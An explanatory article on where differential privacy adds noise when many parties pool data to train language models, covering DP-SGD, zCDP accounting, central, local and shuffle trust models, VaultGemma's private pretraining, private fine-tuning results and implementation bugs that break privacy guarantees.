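# Where differential privacy adds its noise when many parties pool data to train a large model

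## Differential privacy, noise and who sees the data

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits what results computed from people's data reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. A data holder meets the standard by adding random noise, in an amount worked out beforehand. The US Census Bureau did this for the redistricting data from the 2020 census, and Apple has done it to estimate which emojis are popular. In machine learning, the released result is a trained model.

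Large language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them word for word. Google tested for this in *VaultGemma* (2025), its report on a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The team took about a million samples of training text, gave each model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary model in Google's Gemma family reproduced some of the text. The private model reproduced none that the team could detect, though on standard tests it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

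Google held all of VaultGemma's training data, so Google added the noise. Deciding who should add it is harder when hospitals, banks or millions of phone owners pool data to train one model. Anyone who handles the data before someone adds noise can read it. A *trust model* defines which parties may see the data before that point. The *contributors* are the people, devices or organisations whose data goes into training. A *curator* is a party that contributors trust to hold their raw data, or what they computed from it, and to add the noise.

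### The definition

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) introduces differential privacy with a hospital database that has one row per patient. An analyst asks for the average bill. The answer should be much the same whether or not any particular patient's row is in the database, so that nobody can identify a patient from the answer.

To make this exact, call two datasets *neighbours* if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

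Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The pair (ε, δ) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean more privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output does not depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues report that people usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and accept values up to 10 in deep learning. The bound is a worst case over all datasets and outcomes, so a large ε does not prove that a model leaks, but the privacy guarantee is weak.

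The allowance δ should be well below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would still expose one person on average. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish this catastrophic kind of failure from a graceful kind, in which the bound for ε occasionally fails to hold but a somewhat looser one still does. The common ways of adding noise, including the one below, fail gracefully.

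A record, or *privacy unit*, may be one text sequence, everything one person wrote or everything one organisation holds. Choosing the unit is a separate decision that determines what the guarantee hides.

### From updates to a noisy sum

Federated training is the usual way for many parties to train one model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the contributors. Each contributor computes an *update* from its own data and returns it. The update is either a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters) or the resulting change in the parameters. The server sums the updates, adjusts the model and starts another round.

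Google has trained phone keyboard models this way, and organisations also use the method. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear weapons laboratories that continued training Llama language models of up to 70 billion parameters, with only model weights crossing between sites. This arrangement does not by itself guarantee privacy. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), someone who knows the previous model and one person's update can in some cases infer a training example.

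Making the sum private requires limiting how much one contributor can change it. The *sensitivity* of a calculation, written Δ, is the largest change in its result between any two neighbouring datasets. A raw update can be arbitrarily large, so the sensitivity of a raw sum has no limit. *Clipping* sets a limit by shrinking any update longer than a fixed maximum to that maximum, while keeping its direction. An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a maximum of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one contributor then changes the sum by a length of at most 1.

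The *Gaussian mechanism* adds independent noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The *noise multiplier* is σ divided by the clipping length. DP-SGD, the most common algorithm for private training, repeats this procedure at every step. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) summarizes a step as computing a gradient for each training example in a random batch, clipping each gradient, adding noise and averaging.

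Suppose four people each contribute an update that is a single number: 0.4, −0.2, 0.9 and 3.0. With a clipping length of 1, the last update shrinks to 1.0 and the sum is 2.1. The noise multiplier is 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise drawn is −0.6, the released sum is 1.5.

Without the fourth person, the exact sum is 1.1, and a draw of +0.4 would have produced the same 1.5. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at 1.5 shows that this release is about 1.1 times as probable without her as with her, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether she took part. But if she took part and the noise was +2, the release would have been 4.1, which is about twelve times as probable with her as without her. Draws that high or higher come up about 2% of the time, and there is no limit to how much the rarest ones can reveal. No finite ε covers them all, so the Gaussian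 mechanism always needs a δ above zero.

### Measuring the loss with zCDP

The *privacy loss* is the natural logarithm of that probability ratio, where the probability with her included is divided by the probability without her. It is −0.1 for the first draw and 2.5 for the second. In this example, a draw z produces a loss of z + ½, so the loss follows a bell curve with mean ½ and variance 1.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, turned this pattern into a definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how dissimilar two probability distributions are, which has an adjustable order α. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence between its outputs on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ρα, for every α above 1. Roughly, the privacy loss must behave like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The Gaussian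 mechanism meets the condition exactly, with

ρ = Δ² / 2σ².

For the four-person sum this gives ρ = ½, which agrees with the mean and variance above. Using ρ is convenient for training because it adds up over rounds.

Most people still want the answer as (ε, δ), and the conversion takes two lines. Bun and Steinke show that under ρ-zCDP the probability of a loss above ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives

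ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

One value of ρ thus gives a range of budgets, with a larger ε for each smaller δ. For ρ = ½ and δ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives an ε of about 6.6. A direct calculation from the two bell curves gives about 5.8, so the formula's value is a safe overestimate.

Because the conversion from ρ to ε involves a square root, ε falls more slowly than ρ. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a new Google keyboard model with ρ = 0.215, down from 0.641 for its predecessor, which they correctly describe as a budget three times smaller. At δ = 10⁻⁸, ε falls from about 7.5 to about 4.2.

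The privacy budget also depends on the definition of "neighbour". Bun and Steinke define neighbouring datasets as differing by the replacement of one record, while Ponomareva and colleagues add or remove one. Replacing an update can move a clipped sum by up to twice the clipping length, so Δ doubles and ρ quadruples, from ½ to 2 in the example. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the ε from the formula rises from 6.6 to 14.1 with no change in the noise. Two published budgets are comparable only if they use the same definition. The four-person sum and the running example set up below both use adding or removing.

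zCDP has a competitor, Gaussian differential privacy, which compares a procedure with the task of telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres lie μ apart. The four-person sum has μ = 1. Every procedure with a given μ satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, but the reverse fails at the same calibration. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) derives the best possible way back, with μ always between √(πρ) and √(8ρ). For ρ = ½ it returns a μ of about 1.28. Somebody who converts a Gaussian mechanism to zCDP and back therefore ends up with a weaker guarantee than the true one. The two frameworks agree up to a constant factor, and the choice between them matters much less than the question of whose view the calculation covers.

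### Who is looking

In the formula, A(D) stands for whatever a particular observer sees. A guarantee proved for one observer need not hold for another. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the simplest example, an intruder who breaks into a server holding all the raw data. Differential privacy does not help in this case because it protects only the output.

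Several parties can observe federated training. Whoever runs the server receives every contributor's messages in every round. An *honest-but-curious* operator follows the protocol and reads what it can, while a malicious one may also tamper with the protocol. Contributors receive the model in each round they join, and they know their own updates. If nineteen of twenty organisations knew the exact sum of all twenty updates and worked together, they could subtract their own updates to recover the twentieth's. The cloud operator, which owns the machines the server runs on, may be a different company from the one running the training, and it can read the server's memory unless special hardware protects it. Users of the finished model normally see the least, since they can only query it or, if the developer releases its parameters, inspect those.

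Bun and Steinke prove that further processing of a private output, without using the data again, cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. So a budget proved against someone who sees every noisy sum also covers anyone who sees only the final model. The reverse is not true, so a developer can truthfully publish a small ε for the finished model while the server operator reads each contributor's unprotected update.

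A full statement of a privacy guarantee has to include the conditions under which it holds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a system with one ε for the server's administrator and a smaller one for the analysts who receive results. The administrator's ε might hold only if the administrator does not interfere with the server and controls no more than a certain fraction of the contributors. If either condition fails, some privacy may remain, but with a larger ε.

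### A running example

We can compare the trust models using a single example. The model being trained has one billion parameters, so each update is a list of one billion numbers. Contributors' updates are clipped to length 1, the noise multiplier is 1, and δ is 10⁻⁸. The contributors are either one million people or twenty organisations, and all of them take part in every round.

In both cases, one release of the noisy sum then has a privacy loss of ρ = ½, or an ε of at most 6.6. The number of contributors does not affect this calculation. However, the guarantee covers one person's data in the first case and an entire organisation's data in the second.

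VaultGemma, which also has one billion parameters, shows that the example's model size is realistic. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614. This is less noise than in the example, but the total budget is still ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two differences explain much of this. Google's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each step used a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, so any given sequence was absent from most steps. Google also used a third convention for neighbours, "zeroing-out", which blanks a record instead of removing it. Like removal, this changes a clipped sum by at most the clipping length.

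A billion parameters is still small compared with frontier scale, which Kotevska and colleagues associate with tens to hundreds of billions. They write that methods for improving the trade-off between privacy and accuracy have worked in controlled settings but not yet on deployed systems of that size. Daly and colleagues had trained models of only up to 10 million parameters in their new system.

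### Three trust models

Canonne (2020), in *Trust Models, and Notions of Privacy*, treats the choice of trust model as a question of whom users trust with their sensitive data. They trust the server in the central model, nobody in the local model, and only an intermediary that shuffles their reports in the shuffle model.

The same inequality applies in all three models, but to a different observer's view in each. In the central model, A(D) is what the curator publishes. In the local model, it is a single contributor's report, which must look much the same whatever that contributor's data is, because the server is the observer. In the shuffle model, it is the whole batch of reports after mixing. *RAIN* (2026) states the shuffle condition for the complete pipeline, including the server's final analysis. But the server is untrusted, so the bound must already hold for the mixed reports it receives.

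NIST describes a shuffler that adds some noise of its own, whereas the shuffler in *Learning from End User Data with Shuffled Differential Privacy over Kernel Densities* (2025) only makes the reports anonymous. The table follows the second description. Its last column matters most when something goes wrong. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) points out that a breach of the central collector can leak everybody's data, and *Distributed HDMM* (2025) warns that confidentiality in the shuffle model fails if the shuffler and the server collude.

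| Trust model | Who adds the noise | Who sees raw data | What contributors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The curator, after collecting the data | The curator | The curator's honesty and competence, and the security of its machines |
| Local | Each contributor, before sending | Only the contributor | Only the software that adds their own noise |
| Shuffle | Each contributor, before sending | Only the contributor | Their own software, and a shuffler that hides who sent what and does not collude with the server |

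## The central model: a trusted curator adds the noise once

In the central model, the curator adds noise once to the sum, and that noise protects every contributor, so this model needs less noise than the local and shuffle models. But contributors must trust the curator with everything they send.

### One step of DP-SGD

Martín Abadi and colleagues published DP-SGD in 2016, and nearly all private training with a curator still uses it or a close relative. One step goes like this:

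1. The curator draws a random batch, including each record independently with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to the maximum length.
4. It sums the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to the sum, with one independent draw for each parameter of the model.
6. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and passes the result to the optimiser, the routine that changes the parameters.

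Most of the added computation comes from calculating a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only the batch average, which hardware can compute without forming the individual gradients. But clipping only the average would not protect anyone. Suppose 999 gradients have length 0.1 and one has length 10,000. The average has a length of about 10 and points in almost the same direction as the outlier, so even after clipping, one record determines nearly the whole update. If the curator first clips each gradient to a length of at most 1, the outlier can move the average by at most 0.001.

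The random draw in step 1 lowers the privacy budget because an observer cannot tell which steps used a given record. Step 6 uses the expected batch size because the actual size depends on who is in the data. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, even the total number of records is private, so the curator may not use it to set the sampling probability. The curator can instead estimate the total with a little noise, or adopt the zeroing-out convention, under which the total is public.

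Step 6 only processes a result that is already private, so the curator can use any optimiser. McKenna and colleagues use Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

### The running example with a curator

In the running example all contributors take part in every round, so their number, n, takes the place of the batch size. With a clipping length and a noise multiplier of 1, the curator adds a draw with standard deviation 1 to each of the d = 1 billion entries of the sum. The squares of those draws add up to about d, so the noise has a length of about √d, or 31,600. Dividing by n gives the noise in the average update:

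noise length ≈ √d / n.

With one million people, the noise in the average has a length of about 0.03. The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1, so the noise is about 3% of the largest possible signal. With twenty organisations, the noise length is about 1,600. The difference comes from the divisor, because the curator adds the same amount of noise in both cases.

Comparing lengths is crude and can mislead in either direction. The signal reaches length 1 only if all the clipped updates point the same way. If a million updates pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 1/√n, or 0.001, and the noise would be thirty times longer than the signal. Real updates fall between these two cases.

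However, noise partly cancels over many rounds. A signal that keeps pointing the same way grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, while independent noise grows only as √T. After 100 rounds, the million people's signal could have length 100, compared with about 0.3 for the noise. The twenty organisations would need 2.5 million rounds for their signal to match the noise, which is not realistic, and each round would add another ½ to the total ρ.

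The noise also spreads evenly over a billion directions, while useful gradients occupy few of them. Along any single direction, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/n, which is 0.05 even for the twenty organisations. But the curator does not know in advance which directions are useful, so each update also moves the model randomly along all the others.

In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) compare the noise with the signal in a network's weight matrices using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. A 1,000-by-10,000 matrix of independent draws with standard deviation 1 has a length of about 3,200 but a spectral norm of only about 130. One record's gradient, which they treat as a matrix of rank one, has the same size on both measures. Comparing lengths would therefore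 overstate the noise in this layer by a factor of about 24. Wang and colleagues regard noise larger than the signal as inevitable in large models, but they note that training can still produce useful models despite it.

So training may fail with a noise length of 0.03 or work with one above 1. But for a fixed model and fixed clipping, less noise is always better, so the ratio of two noise lengths is a fair way to compare two trust models.

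### Small models and very large batches

McKenna and colleagues have the most systematic measurements of how much noise a language model tolerates. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. The runs lasted up to 128,000 steps and covered 18 noise levels as well as no noise.

McKenna and colleagues measure noise by the *noise-batch ratio*, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. With a clipping length of 1, it equals the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the average gradient. The ratio is a better guide to how well the model learns than the noise multiplier, which matters for privacy. Once they had measured the loss for each combination of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio, they could calculate the best achievable result for a given dataset, privacy budget and amount of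 computation.

Their noise-batch ratios run from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.016. The running example with a million people has a ratio of 10⁻⁶, near the low end of that range. With twenty organisations, the ratio is 0.05, about three times their highest.

Private training works best with smaller models than ordinary training does. Clipping limits a gradient's length to 1 however many entries it has, but the curator adds separate noise to every entry, so extra parameters add noise without adding signal. For training that uses 10²² arithmetic operations, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ for ordinary training.

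Large batches help because the noise on the sum has a fixed size, so doubling the batch halves the noise in the average. In ordinary training, one step on 1,000 examples does about as much good as 1,000 steps on one example each, up to a certain batch size. In private training, the single large step is better, but the benefit of larger batches eventually runs out. Each record takes part more often in larger batches, which uses up more of the privacy budget, so the curator has to raise the noise multiplier. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Ponomareva and colleagues that puts the turning point near N√(ε/T), where N is the number of contributors and T the number of steps.

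The table gives their best configurations at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸, with enough computation that more would hardly help. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Contributors | Best model size | Steps | Batch size | N√(ε/T) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 1,800 | 4,100 | 4,700 | 770 |
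| 1 million | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 25,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 190,000 | 17 |
| 100 million | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 900,000 | 5 |

The rule of thumb predicts the batch sizes well. At the same ε, the model also improves greatly with more contributors, from learning very little with 100,000 people to being quite good with 100 million.

For one million contributors, McKenna and colleagues find that the best model has between 4.6 million and 49 million parameters at every privacy budget they list, from ε = 1 to ε = 64. The billion-parameter model of the running example is far too large to train from scratch on a million people's data, so the example makes more sense as a million people adapting an existing model. To train a billion-parameter model well from scratch, they suggest data from about a billion people, 10²³ operations and a generous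 ε of about 10.

Raising the privacy budget ε does not quickly restore the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues find that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter works best. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against someone testing whether a record was in the training data, the best ratio behaves more like it does at ε = 1 than without noise.

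These numbers come from one family of models and one dataset. McKenna and colleagues also ran every main experiment with 1,024 examples per batch and calculated the effect of larger batches by assuming it depends only on the noise-batch ratio. When they tested this assumption on their smallest model, smaller batches did surprisingly well at the higher noise levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

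### VaultGemma

Google used these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma. This tested the laws on a different kind of model, slightly larger than those originally studied. The team refitted the laws with more careful tuning of the learning rate, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

VaultGemma's noise per step was close to the running example's. Dividing the noise multiplier of 0.614 by the average batch of about 518,000 sequences gives a noise-batch ratio of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Across a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04.

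To process batches that large, Google used 2,048 of its TPU chips. Each chip computed and clipped the gradients of four sequences at a time, in 64 passes per update, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, so *VaultGemma* describes padding small batches and trimming large ones to fit. In practice, the curator's single addition of noise was also split across the 64 passes, each adding a smaller amount that combined to the intended total.

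Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At the ordinary rate of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train a non-private model of about 50 billion parameters. Comparisons between models of equal size therefore leave out part of what Google gave up for privacy, namely the larger model it could have trained with the same hardware.

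Google compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. All scores are percentages, and the last column shows the expected score from random guessing.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
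| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | 33 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

VaultGemma scores below Gemma 3 on every benchmark and roughly level with GPT-2 overall, though GPT-2 is clearly ahead on HellaSwag. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score, which is above even Gemma 3's, looks inconsistent with its other scores. The largest gap is in factual recall, as expected when a method limits the influence of each sequence, since many facts appear in only a few sequences. *VaultGemma* says that the model essentially does not know a private fact that occurs in a single sequence, but generally can know one that occurs in many.

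In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) looked at what VaultGemma does instead of recalling a fact. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. All the articles dated from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 could not have.

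Newer data and methods might explain some of Gemma 3's lead, so Ramesh and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture as VaultGemma and scored 50.3%. But Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, so neither comparison isolates exactly how much privacy lowers the score.

In a separate experiment, the original small GPT-2 was trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. With enough noise for an ε of 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass for 15 passes. These thresholds probably do not carry over to large-scale training, because the dataset was tiny and larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2.

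No larger language model trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared since. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. Google's follow-up talk in June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), was about fine-tuning existing Gemma models with the same software library.

### Private fine-tuning

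Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained, usually on public text, and applies DP-SGD only to the new data. The model has already learned the language from that text, so it has less to learn from the noisy updates. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security, because it may still repeat personal details from its original training text. When organisations pool data to adapt a public model, the guarantee does cover the data they contribute, unless the same text was also in the public training set.

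Many methods also reduce the number of trainable parameters. The most common is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-10,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 88,000 numbers instead of 10 million. *PrivMedChat* (2026) notes that the privacy guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters. With LoRA, the noise multiplier therefore stays the same, but the noise has fewer entries.

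LoRA typically trains about one million parameters in a model of one billion, according to Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. In the running example, that reduces the length of the noise in the average update from 0.03 to 0.001 for a million people, and from about 1,600 to 50 for twenty organisations. By this measure, the case with a million people was already workable and becomes comfortable with LoRA, while the case with twenty organisations remains very difficult.

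Experiments disagree about how much it helps to train only a few parameters. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, at ε = 4. On judging whether film reviews are positive, accuracy was 95.1% without privacy, 88.8% with private LoRA and 75.9% with private training of all parameters. On a harder task with three possible answers, accuracy was 87.8% without privacy, 43.3% with private LoRA and 33.5% with private training of all parameters, which is no better than guessing. Private training of small adapter modules inserted between the layers reached 75.7% on the harder task.

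However, Zheng and colleagues used batches of only 32 examples. Given what McKenna and colleagues found about batch size, this severely handicaps training all the parameters, and a fair comparison would use much larger batches. By contrast, *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) found that training all the parameters worked better than LoRA on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. At ε = 5, private training of all parameters reached a perplexity of about 47.8 (lower is better), compared with 53.8 for LoRA and 48.7 for TTLoRA, a more compressed variant. If gradients occupy few directions, noise in the other directions may do less damage than its total size suggests. Training fewer parameters also limits what the model can learn.

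Zheng and colleagues' own method finds the 32 or 64 directions in which fine-tuning moves the model most and adds noise only there. With directions found without noise, its accuracy was nearly as good as training without privacy, at 93.2% on the film reviews and 86.8% on the three-way task. But computing those directions from the private data without noise would leak information that the stated privacy budget does not cover. When the team used ε = 3 to find the directions privately and ε = 1 to train, accuracy fell to 78.9% and 35.8%. The usable version takes the directions from a related public dataset, and it reached 90.1% with directions learned from another set of film reviews.

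Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, choose which layers to train. They first generate synthetic data privately, then test candidate sets of layers on it to avoid using privacy budget on every comparison. During these tests they disturb the model by as much as the real noise would, and in the most harmful direction, because noise may easily damage a layer that is useful in ordinary training. At ε = 5, their method raised the average accuracy of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, from 65.0% to 67.3%. They still describe the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

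Ramesh and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On recent AI topics, which GPT-J could not have known about, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model gained no measurable factual knowledge from the articles at the stricter budget. Private fine-tuning seems to work much better for teaching a model a task than for teaching it facts.

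Stricter budgets do not always visibly improve protection either. *JUMP* (2026) attacks a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on scientific papers and tries to tell which texts were in the training set. The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.675 against the ordinary model, 0.514 at ε = 10 and 0.502 at ε = 1. Perplexity rose from 4.7 to 7.9 and then to 18.7. Lowering ε from 10 to 1 therefore added little measurable protection and made the model much worse. A stronger attack could reveal a larger difference in protection, whereas the formal guarantee holds against all attacks.

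Marek and colleagues used a stronger attack of this kind, which compares the model with another trained on a different part of the same dataset. On data unlike the original training text, at ε = 8, the attack averaged 0.64 against LoRA and 0.77 against training of all parameters. They conclude that LoRA protects such data best in practice. Their figures need some care, because some of what the attack detects must come from something other than a correctly functioning private training run. At ε = 0.1, no attack should average more than about 0.53 if the training texts are chosen at random, but they report 0.75 for training of all parameters on data similar to the original training text.

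### The curator as a single point of failure

Differential privacy covers only what the curator releases, so it does not protect the raw data or updates, the individual gradients, the exact sum or the noise, all of which the curator holds. Anyone who obtains the noise can subtract it from the released sum to recover the exact sum. A debugging log that records gradients before step 5 can do as much harm as a copy of the dataset.

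A breach or a dishonest employee defeats the privacy guarantee whatever the value of ε, so contributors rely on the curator's access controls and deletion practices as much as on its mathematics.

A court can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had asked it to delete. Those users were not parties to the case. OpenAI's obligation to keep new logs ended that September. The case did not involve differentially private training, but a curator that promises to delete each contributor's update after every round could receive a similar order, and noise in the released model would not protect the stored updates.

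Coding errors are harder to notice, because the model still trains normally and may even perform better. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined an open-source implementation of a new private training method that seemed to outperform the best existing ones by a factor of 30. They audited it by measuring how much the trained models revealed, which gives a lower bound on the true ε. This bound was higher than the maximum ε that the method's developers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that the implementation did not provide the promised privacy.

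A small mistake in the order of operations can break the privacy guarantee. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a published refinement of DP-SGD that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards. With a clipping length of 1 and a batch of 1,000, the correct order lets one record move the average by at most 0.001. In the faulty order, a record's gradient of length 1,000 shrinks to length 1, passes through the clipping unchanged and moves the result by 1. Noise set for a maximum of 0.001 is a thousand times too small for that record. Typical gradients give almost the same result in either order, so ordinary testing would probably miss the error.

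Such mistakes also occur outside experimental code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) audited several libraries for differential privacy and found that Diffprivlib's linear regression and the Private-PGM library both underestimated sensitivity, so they added too little noise. Code from the company MOSTLY AI miscounted the privacy budget and made decisions based on raw data. In another case, the software calculated its sampling rate from the exact number of records, the technicality McKenna and colleagues warn about. This leak is probably minor in practice, but it means the privacy proof does not apply to the program.

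The noise also fails to protect the data if an attacker can predict the random number generator's output, because they can then work out the noise and remove it. *JUMP* reports that its private training runs did not use the secure generator. This shortcut is understandable in an experiment, but it would be a serious flaw in a system that handles real people's data.

Contributors cannot detect any of these failures from the finished model or its published ε. Audits like that of Tramèr and colleagues can prove that a guarantee is false, but not that it is true. Specialised hardware can confirm which program the curator ran, but someone still has to check that the program is correct.

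## The local model: every contributor adds noise before sending

The local model needs no curator, because contributors add noise to their own data before anyone else sees it. The idea is about forty years older than differential privacy. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a survey method that lets people respond to an embarrassing question without revealing their true answer.

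### Randomised response

Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses two coins, gives the opposite of the true answer if both land heads, and otherwise tells the truth. Each answer is therefore true with probability ¾.

A single "yes" reveals only a little. An observer who thought someone had a 30% chance of being a cheat should raise that estimate to 56% after a "yes" and lower it to 12.5% after a "no".

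The raw count is biased, but the researcher can correct it. If 3,000 people have cheated, about 2,250 of them say "yes", and so do about 1,750 of the 7,000 honest people, for a total of 4,000. With no cheats at all, the researcher would expect 2,500 false "yes" answers. Each actual cheat raises the expected count by ½, because the chance of a "yes" goes from ¼ to ¾. So the researcher subtracts 2,500 from 4,000 and divides by ½, which gives 3,000. In general, if k of n people say "yes" and each tells the truth with probability p, the estimate is

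(k − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1).

The estimate is right on average, but the coin flips add noise. In this example, the number of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 43, and dividing by ½ doubles that to about 87.

### The definition

A *local randomiser* R is the procedure that a contributor applies to its own data to produce a report. It is (ε, δ)-locally differentially private if, for every two possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible reports,

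Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the survey, cheats are three times as likely as honest people to say "yes", and honest people are three times as likely as cheats to say "no". The method therefore has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

The inputs x and x′ can be any two values, so the definition considers replacing one input with another rather than adding or removing one. The allowance δ matters less here than in the central model. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Asi, Feldman and Talwar, 2022) notes that anyone can convert a local randomiser with a small δ into one with δ = 0 while barely changing its reports.

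### Why the error grows with √n

A curator who saw the true answers could publish the count at the same ε with a typical error of 1.3 people instead of 87. The curator would add a single draw from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the bell curve and achieves δ = 0.

The local model has a larger error than a curator would because it adds up many independent noise draws. A Laplace draw that protects one person in a count has variance 2/ε². If all n people add their own draw, the variances add up to 2n/ε², so the standard deviation is √n times larger. The error in the count grows from about 1/ε with a curator to about √n/ε in the local model. As a share of all contributors, the error is 1/(ε√n) instead of 1/(εn). A million people reporting locally therefore give about the same accuracy as a thousand people with a curator.

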